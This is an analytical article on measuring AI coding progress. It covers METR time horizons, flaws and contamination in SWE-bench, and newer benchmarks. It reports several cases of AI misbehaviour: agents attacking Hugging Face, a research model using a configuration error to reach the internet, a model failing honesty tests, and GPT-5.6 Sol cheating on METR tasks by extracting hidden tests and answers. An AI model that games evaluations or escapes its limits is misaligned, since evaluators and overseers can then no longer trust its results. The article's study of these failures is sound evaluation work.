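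The price of a given level of performance is falling, however. According to ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6.2 Astra」発表 表計算やスライドに強いシゴデキAI*, OpenAI reported that its new flagship beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 percentage points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost per task. Price cuts alone can't explain the saving. OpenAI cut the price of repeated input by 60% and of everything else by 20%, so the same tokens would still have cost at least 40% as much as before at list prices, and the new model must have needed fewer of them. On FrontierCode 2.0, which checks whether changes to real code are good enough to accept, OpenAI's smaller model, GPT-6.2 Sol, came within half a point of Astra at about a fifth of the cost.

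These are OpenAI's own figures, and they don't contradict Ord's claim about cost. A task at the limit of last year's agents can become cheap while the longest task this year's agents can manage costs more than ever. Judging whether there is a plateau requires knowing if the length of task an agent can complete for a fixed sum, say $100, is still rising. OpenAI's figures suggest that performance per dollar is improving quickly, but they are for whole benchmarks, with no separate results for long and short tasks.

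### Pauses and a shelved release

Some inputs to progress fell in 2026 because companies decided to slow down. OpenAI paused some of its training twice within two months. In August, after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, it stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that its largest planned run stayed on hold while the company conducted smaller ones. In September, after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training restarted on 1 October.

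Pauses this short barely affect a trend. If horizons double every four months and all progress stops for the combined 25 days, horizons end up about 13% below where they would have been, then grow at the same rate as before. This gap is far smaller than METR's measurement error. The effect could be larger if work took time to restart, or smaller if researchers made progress on other things during the pauses.

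New safeguards also require ongoing compute. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the inference compute it covers (the computation used to run models rather than train them). If that reduced the company's useful compute by the same proportion, it would cancel about two months of growth at the old seven-month doubling time. This would be a one-time loss unless monitoring took a growing share of compute.

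The cancelled release is more visible in public data. In late September, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the model had failed tests of safety and alignment, including honesty. The cancellation left OpenAI without a new public flagship from early September until GPT-6.2 Astra appeared on 17 November. OpenAI's list of releases includes two smaller models from that period, GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September and GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October. Someone who plotted only the flagships at the end of October could have mistaken the gap for the start of a stall.

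Later models suggest that the delay was deliberate. Seven weeks after the cancellation, OpenAI had a flagship that scored higher than the last public one at a much lower cost, and Anthropic and Google had released stronger models in the same period. A technical limit would more likely have caused smaller gains at several companies after training resumed. GPT-6.1 Astra itself is harder to classify, because a model that its developer can't make honest enough to release also has a technical problem, even if it writes excellent code.

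Plotting capability against training compute instead of time would more directly distinguish a pause in training from a limit in the training methods. During a pause, the company uses no compute on the paused run and gains no capability from it, so the curve keeps its shape. If the methods are reaching a limit, each additional unit of compute adds less capability, so the curve flattens. Outsiders can rarely draw this chart because companies seldom publish how much compute their newest models used.

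A longer delay began in November, when Anthropic postponed pre-training its next model until January 2027 at the earliest. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that the company wanted time to improve security and alignment, and that chief executive Dario Amodei said no incident prompted the decision. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using it in research to make later models more capable. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mainly from the reinforcement learning, pre-training and inference teams, and is moving more than 100 others. Smaller research projects continue.

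On the same assumptions as before, a six-week delay would leave horizons about 21% below trend. The loss of researchers could matter more if it lasts, because it slows progress as well as delaying its start. Any effect would probably appear in the models of 2027, when Ord expects the gains from reinforcement learning to fade, so a slowdown that year would fit both explanations.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders can't verify the delay, since nobody else saw the original schedule or will see the day training starts. A company whose methods had stopped working could describe the result as caution. As some evidence against that suspicion, the same article notes that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its stock market filing of 26 October, where a false statement would carry legal risk. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part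 2*, says that Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators who have access similar to an employee's. If they could see when training started and how much compute it used, they could check whether the next model was merely late or also improved less than its compute would predict.

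## Measuring progress by the length of tasks completed

Distinguishing a delayed model from a weak one requires a measure that is comparable across releases. METR's time horizon is the best-known candidate. How much a plateau in this measure would mean depends on how METR calculates it.

### From tasks to a curve

METR first needs tasks of very different lengths. For its original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, it combined 66 new short tasks with two existing collections, HCAST (software tasks that take people from minutes to many hours) and RE-Bench (research engineering problems in machine learning). A program could score every task. The suite later grew from 170 tasks to 228.

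METR then times people on the tasks and averages the attempts that succeeded, which can make hard tasks look shorter than they are. Suppose three programmers try to repair a broken database. One finishes in four hours, another finishes in six, and the third gives up after twelve. The average of the successes is five hours, although a typical programmer would probably need longer. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed attempts would raise the models' horizons by 28–47%. When nobody completed a task, METR had to estimate the time.

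The people who make the timed attempts are skilled programmers, but the code is new to them. Naam notes that an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times faster. If experts were ten times faster on every task, a 12-hour horizon would shrink to 72 minutes of expert time. The trend would shift later by a little over three doublings, or about 13 months at the recent pace, but the doubling time would stay the same.

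The measured rate of progress would change if the expert's advantage depended on the length of the task. If newcomers always spent two hours reading the code before starting, tasks that take them 3 hours and 34 hours would take an expert 1 hour and 32 hours. An agent that advanced from the first task to the second would then improve 11-fold on METR's scale and 32-fold on the expert's. If expertise helps more on longer tasks, METR's line climbs too fast. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that METR timed a very small and biased sample of its own peers. That is a good reason to distrust the difference between a 10-hour horizon and a 15-hour one, but it matters less for detecting a plateau, unless the bias grows with task length.

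Next, the agent attempts each task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve that relates its success rate to the logarithm of the human time. METR (2026) gives the mathematics in a note on its modelling assumptions, which comes to this:

success at length t = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For each model, METR chooses the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable. The horizon at success rate p is h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β), so the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

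A curve through Claude Opus 4.5's two horizons on the original suite (4 hours 49 minutes at 50%, 27 minutes at 80%) has a β of about 0.58 and implies these success rates:

| Time a skilled person needs | Expected success |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 96% |
| 15 minutes | 85% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 16 hours | 33% |
| 40 hours | 22% |

The success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer. This model would fail about one in seven tasks that take a person 15 minutes, but would complete more than a fifth of those that take a full working week.

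According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, older models had about the same 80% horizon as Opus 4.5. In late 2025, progress therefore appeared to stall at the 80% level while the 50% horizon set a record. In the formula, h had gone up and β had gone down, and the two changes cancelled out at 80%. The apparent stall was weak evidence of a plateau in reliability because estimates of the model's 80% horizon vary widely.

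In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus thinks a 50% success rate is too low a bar and points out that METR has no results at 95% or 99%. This is a fair criticism of how useful the agents are, since few people would hand work to one that fails half the time. It is a weaker criticism of the measurement, because the data give the most precise estimate at the 50% point, where passes and failures are most evenly mixed. The curve above would put the 95% horizon of Opus 4.5 at about two minutes, but a few faulty short tasks could change that estimate substantially.

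Marcus also points out that when a model's 50% horizon is too long for the task suite to measure, its 80% horizon is still well within the suite's range. Naam puts the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, which METR could no longer measure properly at 50%, at four hours. METR could therefore keep looking for a stall at 80% for some time after it can no longer detect one at 50%, as long as it took into account how much the 80% estimate depends on the slope.

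### The series and its revisions

The table shows METR's 50% horizons for some leading models. The values up to Claude Opus 4.6 are Lee's rounded figures.

| Model | Date | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
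| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 (added to METR's chart) | at least 16 hours |

Before rounding, GPT-4's horizon was about 3.5 minutes. The series shows no sign of a stall up to Opus 4.6. The last entry is a lower bound, so it can't show whether growth sped up or slowed after February.

The estimated doubling time depends on the starting date. In January 2026, METR (2026) published a revised suite, Time Horizon 1.1, which gave a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Later estimates from several groups came to about four months. These estimates and the 89-day figure cover different periods, so comparing them could wrongly suggest that progress had slowed by a quarter.

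Part of any speed-up could also come from the uneven scale that Fithian found, on which tasks of about 2 to 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty. The leading models' horizons passed through that range between GPT-4 and o1, so progress in those years may look faster than it was. The uneven scale can't explain the growth from o1 to Opus 4.6, all of which took place above 30 minutes. Over those 14 months the horizon grew 18-fold, doubling every 3.4 months.

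In its January revision, METR re-estimated scores for only 14 of the 33 models it had scored earlier. It left out the others because companies had withdrawn them, they would have needed major changes to the harness, or they had been too far behind the frontier to affect the trend. Most of the new estimates fell within the old confidence intervals, which is some reassurance that the method is sound. The trend still depended on which tasks were in the suite, so a change in doubling time between two versions of the suite may reflect the different tasks more than the models.

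In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The software had been adding a penalty that favoured flatter curves, which inflated the time horizons of the best models most. These models pass nearly everything except the longest tasks, and a flatter curve through mostly successful results falls to 50% at a longer task length. Removing the penalty cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. This is a small correction, equal to less than six weeks of progress at a doubling time of four months, but it affected the newest points, which matter most when looking for a stall.

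### Running out of long tasks

To place the 50% point, METR needs tasks that the model fails. If a model passes most of the longest tasks in the suite, the fitted curve crosses 50% beyond the data, and many different curves fit almost equally well. Lee attributes the very wide confidence interval for Opus 4.6 to this problem. METR's David Rein warned readers at the time, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it".

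Only 31 of the suite's 228 tasks took eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of these and estimated the rest. About five tasks in the whole suite took 16 hours or longer. With so few tasks, chance can strongly affect an agent's score. An agent that can do exactly half of all 16-hour tasks would pass at least four out of five, or at most one out of five, 38% of the time. In its progress report for February 2026, METR (2026) called the suite "nearly saturated" and said that it would have to design longer tasks.

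Until longer tasks were ready, some people estimated horizons indirectly. Naam reports that among the models METR had tested, a difference of about five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index corresponded to one doubling of the 80% horizon, so a model ten points ahead of another should manage tasks four times as long. Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used a similar method with Anthropic's internal version of the index and estimated a horizon of 30 to 40 hours for the most powerful available models.

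Such conversions can't reveal a stall in long tasks, because they assume that performance on long tasks keeps rising with the index. Gains in other skills could raise the index, and the horizon calculated from it, even if performance on long tasks had stopped improving.

### How cheating changed one model's score

METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, before the model's release, exposed another weakness. Notes from the Circus' *The Automated Understudy* reports that the model sometimes looked for the answer instead of doing the work. In some runs it used its intermediate submissions to find out what was in a task's hidden tests, and in others it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

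METR estimated the horizon at about 11.3 hours when it counted the runs with cheating as failures, about 71 hours when it left them out, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR said it considered none of the three estimates robust.

A hypothetical set of ten runs on long tasks shows how the results can spread so far. Suppose the agent succeeds honestly in three, fails honestly in two and cheats successfully in five. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if the cheating runs are excluded and 80% if cheating counts as success. The fitted 50% horizon would therefore tend to be shorter than these tasks in the first case and longer in the other two. Because the fitted curve is so flat, even a moderate change in the success rate shifts the point where it crosses 50% by many hours.

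Going from 11.3 to 270 hours takes 4.6 doublings, or about 18 months at four months per doubling. If the trend had continued from Opus 4.6, the best model in late June would have had a horizon of about 27 hours. A horizon of 11.3 hours makes GPT-5.6 Sol look like the beginning of a stall, while 71 hours makes it look like an acceleration.

The strict count is the right one for users, who get nothing from a solution that passes the tests without doing the task. But it can understate ability, because an agent that took a shortcut might have been able to do the task honestly. Leaving out the suspect runs can overstate ability, because if the agent cheats mainly when it is stuck, the excluded runs are likely failures. Closing the loophole and running the task again avoids both problems, but METR has to find the loophole first.

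Other models have tried to cheat as GPT-5.6 Sol did. Notes from the Circus reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, said in July that every model it had checked for this behaviour had attempted it. If newer models cheat more often or more skilfully than older ones, their strict scores will understate their progress, while any undetected cheating will make it look greater than it is.

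### Longer and messier tasks

Critics objected to METR's tasks well before the suite ran out of sufficiently hard ones. Witkin calls the tasks contrived, citing differences from real work that METR listed in its own paper. The tasks involve no other people or agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few have severe consequences for a single mistake. Automatic scoring also keeps them from being very open-ended. Ord notes that automatically scored tasks are the best suited to reinforcement learning.

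Agents could therefore have stopped improving at everything else and METR's line would have kept rising.

In its original paper, METR rated its tasks by how messy they were, meaning how closely they resembled real work with its surprises and loose ends. Agents did worse on the messier tasks but improved on them at a similar rate, with no sign of a separate plateau. This evidence is useful because it covers the rate of improvement as well as the level of performance. However, it extends only to early 2025, and even the messy tasks could be scored automatically.

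On 20 November 2026, METR published TH2, a new version of the measure, in an update by Kinniment and colleagues. It covers public models and focuses on abilities that matter for AI research and development. Newsroom America reports that the new suite includes more open-ended tasks as well as far longer ones.

METR has to estimate how long some tasks take people because measuring long tasks is very expensive. Having three people attempt a 200-hour task would take up to 600 hours of skilled work, or 15 working weeks, and one of them might well give up. But estimates add a new source of error for the long tasks needed to test the newest models. Suppose METR estimates 10-hour tasks correctly but estimates that 50-hour tasks take 100 hours. A model that advanced from 10-hour tasks to 50-hour tasks would then seem to have advanced from 10 hours to 100. If the estimates for long tasks were too low,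 progress would look like a slowdown.

The main result is a doubling time of 3.6 months, which multiplies the horizon by ten in a year. A doubling time of four months would multiply it by eight, and seven months by a little over three. The difference between 3.6 and four months is too small to mean much, given the change of tasks. It matters more that the horizon kept rising after METR replaced tasks that could no longer measure further gains. If Claude Mythos Preview had come near the limit of what agents could do, rather than the limit of what the old suite could measure, longer tasks should have shown horizons clustering somewhere above 16 hours.

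Agents did less well on the costlier tasks in the new suite. Their success rates on these tasks are closer to those in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which covers work that the company's researchers gave to agents. This makes the headline horizon a poor guide to how long a task someone can safely delegate at work, although it concerns the level of the capability and not its growth.

### Designing evaluations and judging arguments

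The update also includes tasks that no program can score. In one of them, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers rated the designs. This is a sensible test if the worry is that AI will speed up AI research, because researchers constantly have to decide what is worth measuring. A design can run without errors and still be useless, for instance because every model would pass it or it tests something nobody needs to know.

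Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It also reports that METR described newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". These statements seem to conflict, but perhaps a design can barely meet METR's minimum standard without being one its staff would use. Either way, the results describe a weak capability that has improved within a year, which is evidence against a plateau.

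Verbal grades like these can't show how fast the capability has improved. The distance between grades isn't fixed, so nobody can calculate a doubling time from "clearly below" to "borderline above". If a grade covers a wide range, a model that greatly improved on Opus 5.5 might get the same grade, and the series would look flat. The graders' standards can also change. METR's researchers see more AI-written designs every year, and a proposal that impressed them in 2025 may not impress them in 2026. One remedy would be to mix old and new designs, remove the names, and have the same people rate them all at once.

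In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and fell short of human performance. Programmers face a similar task when they review a proposed design, because they have to judge reasoning that no test can confirm. The comparison with people is a useful reference point, but it doesn't show a trend, and any standard for a good philosophical argument must come from people who may disagree.

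Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticised AI benchmarks, told MIT Technology Review that he welcomed the more creative evaluations and wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish. If he is right, models' judgment could stall for a year or more before anybody had good evidence of it, and it would be equally hard to show that it was still improving.

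### What a stall would look like

METR's chart has a logarithmic vertical axis, so steady exponential growth appears as a straight rising line and a stall as a level one. If the best models released over a year had horizons of 30, 33, 28 and 31 hours, the last would be far below the 240 hours expected from a doubling time of four months. A plateau in the ability to complete long tasks would be the best explanation if the suite had plenty of tasks of 100 hours or more, the models came from several companies, and neither a bigger token budget nor a better harness raised their scores. Horizons of 30, 38, 48 and 60 hours would instead show that progress had slowed but not stopped, with the horizon doubling in about a year.

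A missing point on the chart is not evidence for or against a stall. METR says on *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it updates the series, that it may measure models some time after their release and may skip some releases altogether.

The horizon can also rise while one of the skills behind it doesn't improve. If agents got much better at building new programs from scratch but no better at finding faults in existing ones, the average across a suite containing both kinds of task would still rise. METR could fit a separate curve for each kind, but the old suite had only about five tasks of 16 hours or more, which would have left two or three for each curve. A stall in a single skill would be easiest to see in tasks of an hour or two, because there are more of them to compare.

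Very long horizons are hard to interpret. METR's software tasks have been self-contained, whereas most projects that take people several months involve colleagues, changing plans and regular conversations with a manager. The longer a self-contained task gets, the less it resembles the work people do over the same period. A six-month horizon would therefore not imply that an agent could replace an employee for six months, because the agent might lack an ability the tasks never tested, such as noticing that a customer's needs have changed.

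The measure also cannot detect a plateau in agents' ability to maintain code, because each task ends when the agent submits its work. Code that passes the tests gets full credit even if it makes the web shop harder to change later.

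## Fixed benchmarks and the false plateau of SWE-bench

METR adds longer tasks when the old ones become too easy for agents, but most coding benchmarks keep a fixed set of problems. On SWE-bench, one of the most widely used, faulty problems kept the highest score agents could honestly earn well below 100%, and that limit was easy to mistake for a plateau in their ability.

### How a SWE-bench problem works

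Each problem starts from an issue, which is a bug report or request posted on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. In one issue, the login function in Django, a framework for building websites, queried the database even when nobody had supplied a username. A programmer fixed this by adding two lines that make the function stop early.

As OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains, the agent gets the issue text and the project's code from before the fix. After the agent edits the code, a program runs two sets of tests that the agent hasn't seen. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the fault is fixed. The other set already passes on the old code and is run again to check that the edit hasn't broken anything else. The agent gets credit only if every test passes.

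The original SWE-bench has 2,294 problems from 12 Python projects. When it came out in October 2023, the best model its creators tested solved 1.96% of them. Many problems were unfair, with vague descriptions or tests that rejected correct fixes. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers check 1,699 of the problems, three to a problem, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, counts 231 Django problems among the 500, so nearly half the score depends on fixing faults in one well-known project.

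### The cluster near 80%

In late 2025, the leading models had similar scores. ITPro's *Anthropic announces Claude Opus 4.5, the new AI coding frontrunner* gives 80.9% for Opus 4.5, 77.9% for OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max and 76.2% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5.2 followed in December with 80.0%, according to *How GPT-5.2 stacks up against Gemini 3.0 and Claude Opus 4.5* (Buntz, 2025), which warns that companies reported such figures themselves. OpenAI noted in February 2026 that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, after much larger gains earlier.

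That month, the benchmark's team ran all the models with the same simple harness. Opus 4.5 came first with 76.8%, and the ten best models were within seven points of each other. GPT-5.2 scored 72.8%, 7.2 points less than OpenAI had reported. The choice of harness and settings could therefore matter more than six months of progress at the frontier. The newer Claude Opus 4.6 solved 75.6% of the problems, six fewer than Opus 4.5.

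Bug fixing seemed to have reached a limit on SWE-bench Verified at about four problems in five, but METR's estimated time horizon, though noisy, more than doubled from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6. Because the two measures disagreed, there was good reason to examine the remaining SWE-bench failures before concluding that agents had stopped improving.

### Tests that reject correct solutions

OpenAI examined the 138 problems that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem independently, and another team checked any fault they reported. The reviewers found that serious flaws made 59.4% of the 138 problems extremely difficult or impossible for a model or a person to solve.

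The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that accepted only one particular way of writing the solution. In one problem from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the task is to make the program read a certain kind of annotation. The hidden tests require a function called `get_annotation`, but the issue never mentions that name, so an agent that solves the problem correctly but calls its function something else fails. Another 18.8% had tests for behaviour that the description never mentioned. In one problem from the mathematics library SymPy, the issue describes one fault, but the tests check that three are fixed.

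These percentages refer to the 138 audited problems, not to all 500. The arithmetic for the whole benchmark is:

- flawed problems: 0.594 × 138 ≈ 82
- share of the benchmark: 82 / 500 = 16.4%
- highest score without passing any flawed problem: 100% − 16.4% = 83.6%

An honest agent could occasionally guess the right function name, so about 84% is an approximate ceiling. Close to it, even large improvements barely change the score. The table assumes that an agent fails every flawed problem and a shrinking share of the other 418:

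| Failures on sound problems | Score on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|
| 20% | 66.9% |
| 10% | 75.2% |
| 5% | 79.4% |
| 2.5% | 81.5% |

Each row halves the failure rate, a large improvement in reliability, but the last halving adds only two points. On the same assumption, the rise from 74.9% to 80.9% would mean that failures on sound problems fell from about 10% to 3%, a threefold reduction during what looked like a slowdown.

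### Models that had seen the answers

The assumption that agents fail every flawed problem was wrong for at least one model. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. One of them, from Django, required a setting called `edit_only` that the issue didn't ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that Django had introduced a setting with this name around version 4.1, so the model had evidently learned about the real fix in training.

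This is contamination, the presence of benchmark problems or their solutions in a model's training data. It is hard to avoid here because the projects and the benchmark are both public. To test for it, OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt three other models about every problem for up to 15 turns, varying the prompts to elicit memorized details. GPT-5.2 reproduced the fix to Django's login function. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment from another fix word for word. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a problem's identification number, produced details of the description and the solution.

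GPT-5 had access to the solutions, so it could have revealed some of them. OpenAI used another model to check for such leaks and reviewed the published examples by hand. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to criticise a benchmark on which a competitor was ahead, but it had created SWE-bench Verified and included its own model among the contaminated ones. The evidence is weaker on how much memory raised the overall score, because it shows only that the models remembered some answers.

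By a rough estimate, GPT-5.2 was still failing 12% of the sound problems, rather than the 4% implied by the ceiling alone. Its score of 80% means it solved 400 problems, and if 31 of these were flawed, it solved 369 of the 418 sound ones, or 88%. The benchmark had become a poor measure of ability because flawed tests lowered scores while memorization raised them.

Contamination also explains how a later system could exceed the ceiling. A score of 90% means 450 solved problems, at least 32 of which must be flawed. An agent could pass those by remembering the fix or by correctly guessing what the project's programmers named a function. Guessing correctly takes some knowledge of the project's habits, which helps in real work, but few employers need an agent that can guess an unstated name. If one model scored 80% and the next 90%, the stall would seem to be over even if both were equally good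 at fixing unfamiliar faults.

### SWE-bench Pro

In February, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. Scale AI had designed it with harder problems. The public set has 731 of them, in four programming languages instead of one, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. Scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The 80.3% matches Anthropic's result for Claude Fable 5, which The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains* reports alongside 69.2% for Claude Opus 4.8.

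OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then found that about 30% of the public problems were broken, and withdrew the recommendation. An automated filter first picked out 286 suspicious problems. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the public set). Human engineers, five to a problem, judged 249 broken (34.1%). *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reported a separate audit of the whole set, which found 15–24% of the problems unsolvable.

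Some broken problems don't lower the score, because their tests are so weak that an incomplete fix passes. The human reviewers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 problems. That leaves 180 problems whose faults make an honest pass unlikely, which puts the ceiling at about 75%. The same calculation with the agents' figures gives 77%. Fable 5's score corresponds to about 587 solved problems, at least 26 more than either ceiling allows, so some of the passes probably came from lucky guesses, memory or copying.

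The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes. Such copying could make progress look faster than it is, while faults in SWE-bench Verified could make it look slower.

Scores now differ widely between sources. The AI company Morph lists a company-reported score of 89.9% for Claude Opus 5.5. It also lists results from Scale AI, which runs every model with the same harness, and the best of those is 61.5%, for Meta's Muse Spark 1.1. These are different models, so the harness doesn't explain the whole gap, but plotting both scores on one chart could show a jump or drop in ability that never happened.

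### The current tests

Terminal-Bench 4.0 gives agents 66 tasks to complete by typing commands, in fields that include software, science, security and hardware. Scores on version 2.1 had been nearing the maximum, with GPT-5.5 at 83.4% and Claude Fable 5 at 83.1% on Terminal-Bench's own leaderboard. The top models score under 70% on Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* because the tasks are harder, so the lower scores are not evidence that the models have become worse.

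FrontierCode, from the AI company Cognition, also grades quality that tests miss. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) ask whether a project's maintainers would accept the agent's change. Version 2.0 has 132 private tasks. An attempt scores zero if it fails any essential check, and between 70% and 100% otherwise, according to Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology*. A score of 49% therefore means that between 49% and 70% of attempts passed every essential check.

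These were the leading published scores in November 2026:

| Benchmark | Who ran it | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Artificial Analysis | Kimi K3.1 Pro 67.2%, Gemini 4 Carbon 65.2%, GPT-6.2 Astra 64.1% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 49.1%, Claude Opus 5.5 45.5%, GPT-6 Astra 42.8%, Claude Fable 5.1 32.4% |
| FrontierCode (version and tester not stated) | Published by Tabletowo | Claude Fable 5.2 45.6%, GPT-6.2 Astra 44.2%, GPT-6.2 Sol 43.8% |

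Anthropic's figures come from Newsbricks' *Claude Fable 5.2 & Mythos 5.2 Launches With Major AI Upgrade*, and the last row comes from the Polish site Tabletowo's *OpenAI odzyskuje prowadzenie. GPT-6.2 imponuje wynikami*. The two sources differ by 3.5 points on Fable 5.2, possibly because of different settings. AnotherWrapper's *Terminal-Bench 4.0*, a page that collects scores from elsewhere, ranks Claude Sonnet 5.5 first on that benchmark with 70.6%, but doesn't identify who ran the test. Each task on the benchmark is worth 1.5 points, so first and third place in Artificial Analysis' results are only about two tasks apart.

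The leaders' scores are close together again, at about 65% on one benchmark and 45% on the other. But Anthropic reported a gain of almost 17 points from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 on the same version of FrontierCode. Close scores at one moment show that competitors are equally good, which can be true while all of them are improving.

Progress is difficult to compare over longer periods because the tests change so often. Artificial Analysis launched its Coding Agent Index, an average of three benchmarks, in May 2026. Its code-writing component was first a version of SWE-bench Pro, then DeepSWE, then FrontierCode 1.1, and is now FrontierCode 2.0. None of these has been in the index long enough to show whether scores rose or stalled over a year. Running older models on each new test would link the scores from different tests, but companies sometimes withdraw those models.

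Terminal-Bench has adopted a numbering system that makes such breaks visible. The first number changes when the tasks or the agents' working conditions change, and everyone must then run the models again. The second number changes when only the grading changes, so evaluators can regrade saved work. Artificial Analysis regraded saved work for version 4.1, which makes cheating harder and fixes some grading programs that had rejected valid solutions.

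### When a flat score is evidence of a plateau

A flat score is a reason to investigate, but evaluators should not treat it as a plateau until they have audited the failures, tested the systems on new private tasks, compared results across independent benchmarks and found out how well people do on the same test.

An audit matters most when scores are close to the ceiling. If 30% of a benchmark's tasks were broken, the ceiling would be 70%. Agents stuck at 45% on FrontierCode would still have plenty of room to improve, but on Terminal-Bench 4.0 that ceiling would be within three points of Artificial Analysis' top score. Nothing shows that so many of Terminal-Bench's tasks are broken now, but its maintainers fixed 19 tasks and removed eight others when they prepared version 4.0. Two of the eight were saturated, meaning that every current model the maintainers considered solved them in all five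 attempts. Auditors should also read a sample of the successful attempts, because o3's failures could not have revealed tests that were too easy to pass.

Fresh private tasks can help distinguish skill from memory. If scores are flat on the old benchmark but rise on problems written after the models' training, the old benchmark is at fault. If scores rise only on the old benchmark, contamination is the more likely explanation. However, outsiders can't inspect private tasks for errors. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* labels the previous version "Not enough info". Tasks taken from public projects also aren't fully private. FrontierCode gives no credit to an agent caught looking up the original fix, but that check can't detect when a model remembers the fix from training.

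Agreement between benchmarks is more convincing when different people wrote the tasks, used different sources, and graded the answers in different ways. SWE-bench Verified and Pro both took their problems and tests from the history of public projects, so they had similar faults. A benchmark of another skill can't show by itself whether a plateau is real. Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas*, for example, includes 124 tasks in which agents answer questions about how a large program works. Agents could improve at these while their bug fixing didn't, or the reverse.

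A human score shows how much of the gap between the agents' score and 100% reflects missing ability. Evaluators could give the same issues and code, with the tests hidden, to skilled programmers who had never worked on the projects and so wouldn't remember the fixes. If these programmers passed 82% of SWE-bench Verified, agents stuck at 81% would have little left to gain on it. If they passed 95% while agents from several companies stayed at 81% for a year, with no token limit holding them back, the agents would probably lack an ability that the programmers have.

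## Tests of long software projects

On most of the benchmarks above, the agent makes one change to a program whose structure someone else has already settled. To build a whole program, an agent must also plan the parts before it can test them together, and keep track for hours of what it has decided and what remains to be done. An agent with a large context window may still lack this second ability, which *The Horizon Gap* calls coherence. A coherent agent keeps following one developing plan, without drifting from the goal or contradicting earlier commitments.

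### One project in SWE-Marathon

*SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 20 large projects. In one, the agent must build a workplace chat service like Slack that runs on three servers sharing one data folder. Messages in each channel must be numbered consecutively, even when people post through different servers at the same moment. If one server crashes, the other two must keep working. People must also be able to join through IRC, an older chat protocol. If Redis, a program that passes messages between the servers, stops running, messages must still reach the other servers within five seconds.

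The numbering rule shows why planning matters here. The simplest design lets each server count its own messages, which works as long as the agent tests only one server. With three servers, two messages can get the same number. Fixing this means changing how every server stores and sends messages, so an agent that notices the problem in the first half hour avoids a rewrite in the fifth hour.

A program then runs 129 checks of the service's functions, 11 of the IRC connection and three of how the service behaves after crashes. After that, an AI agent opens the service in a browser and tries to use it as a person would. The submission's score is the lower of the two results. One submission passed the automatic checks, but users could never get past the registration window.

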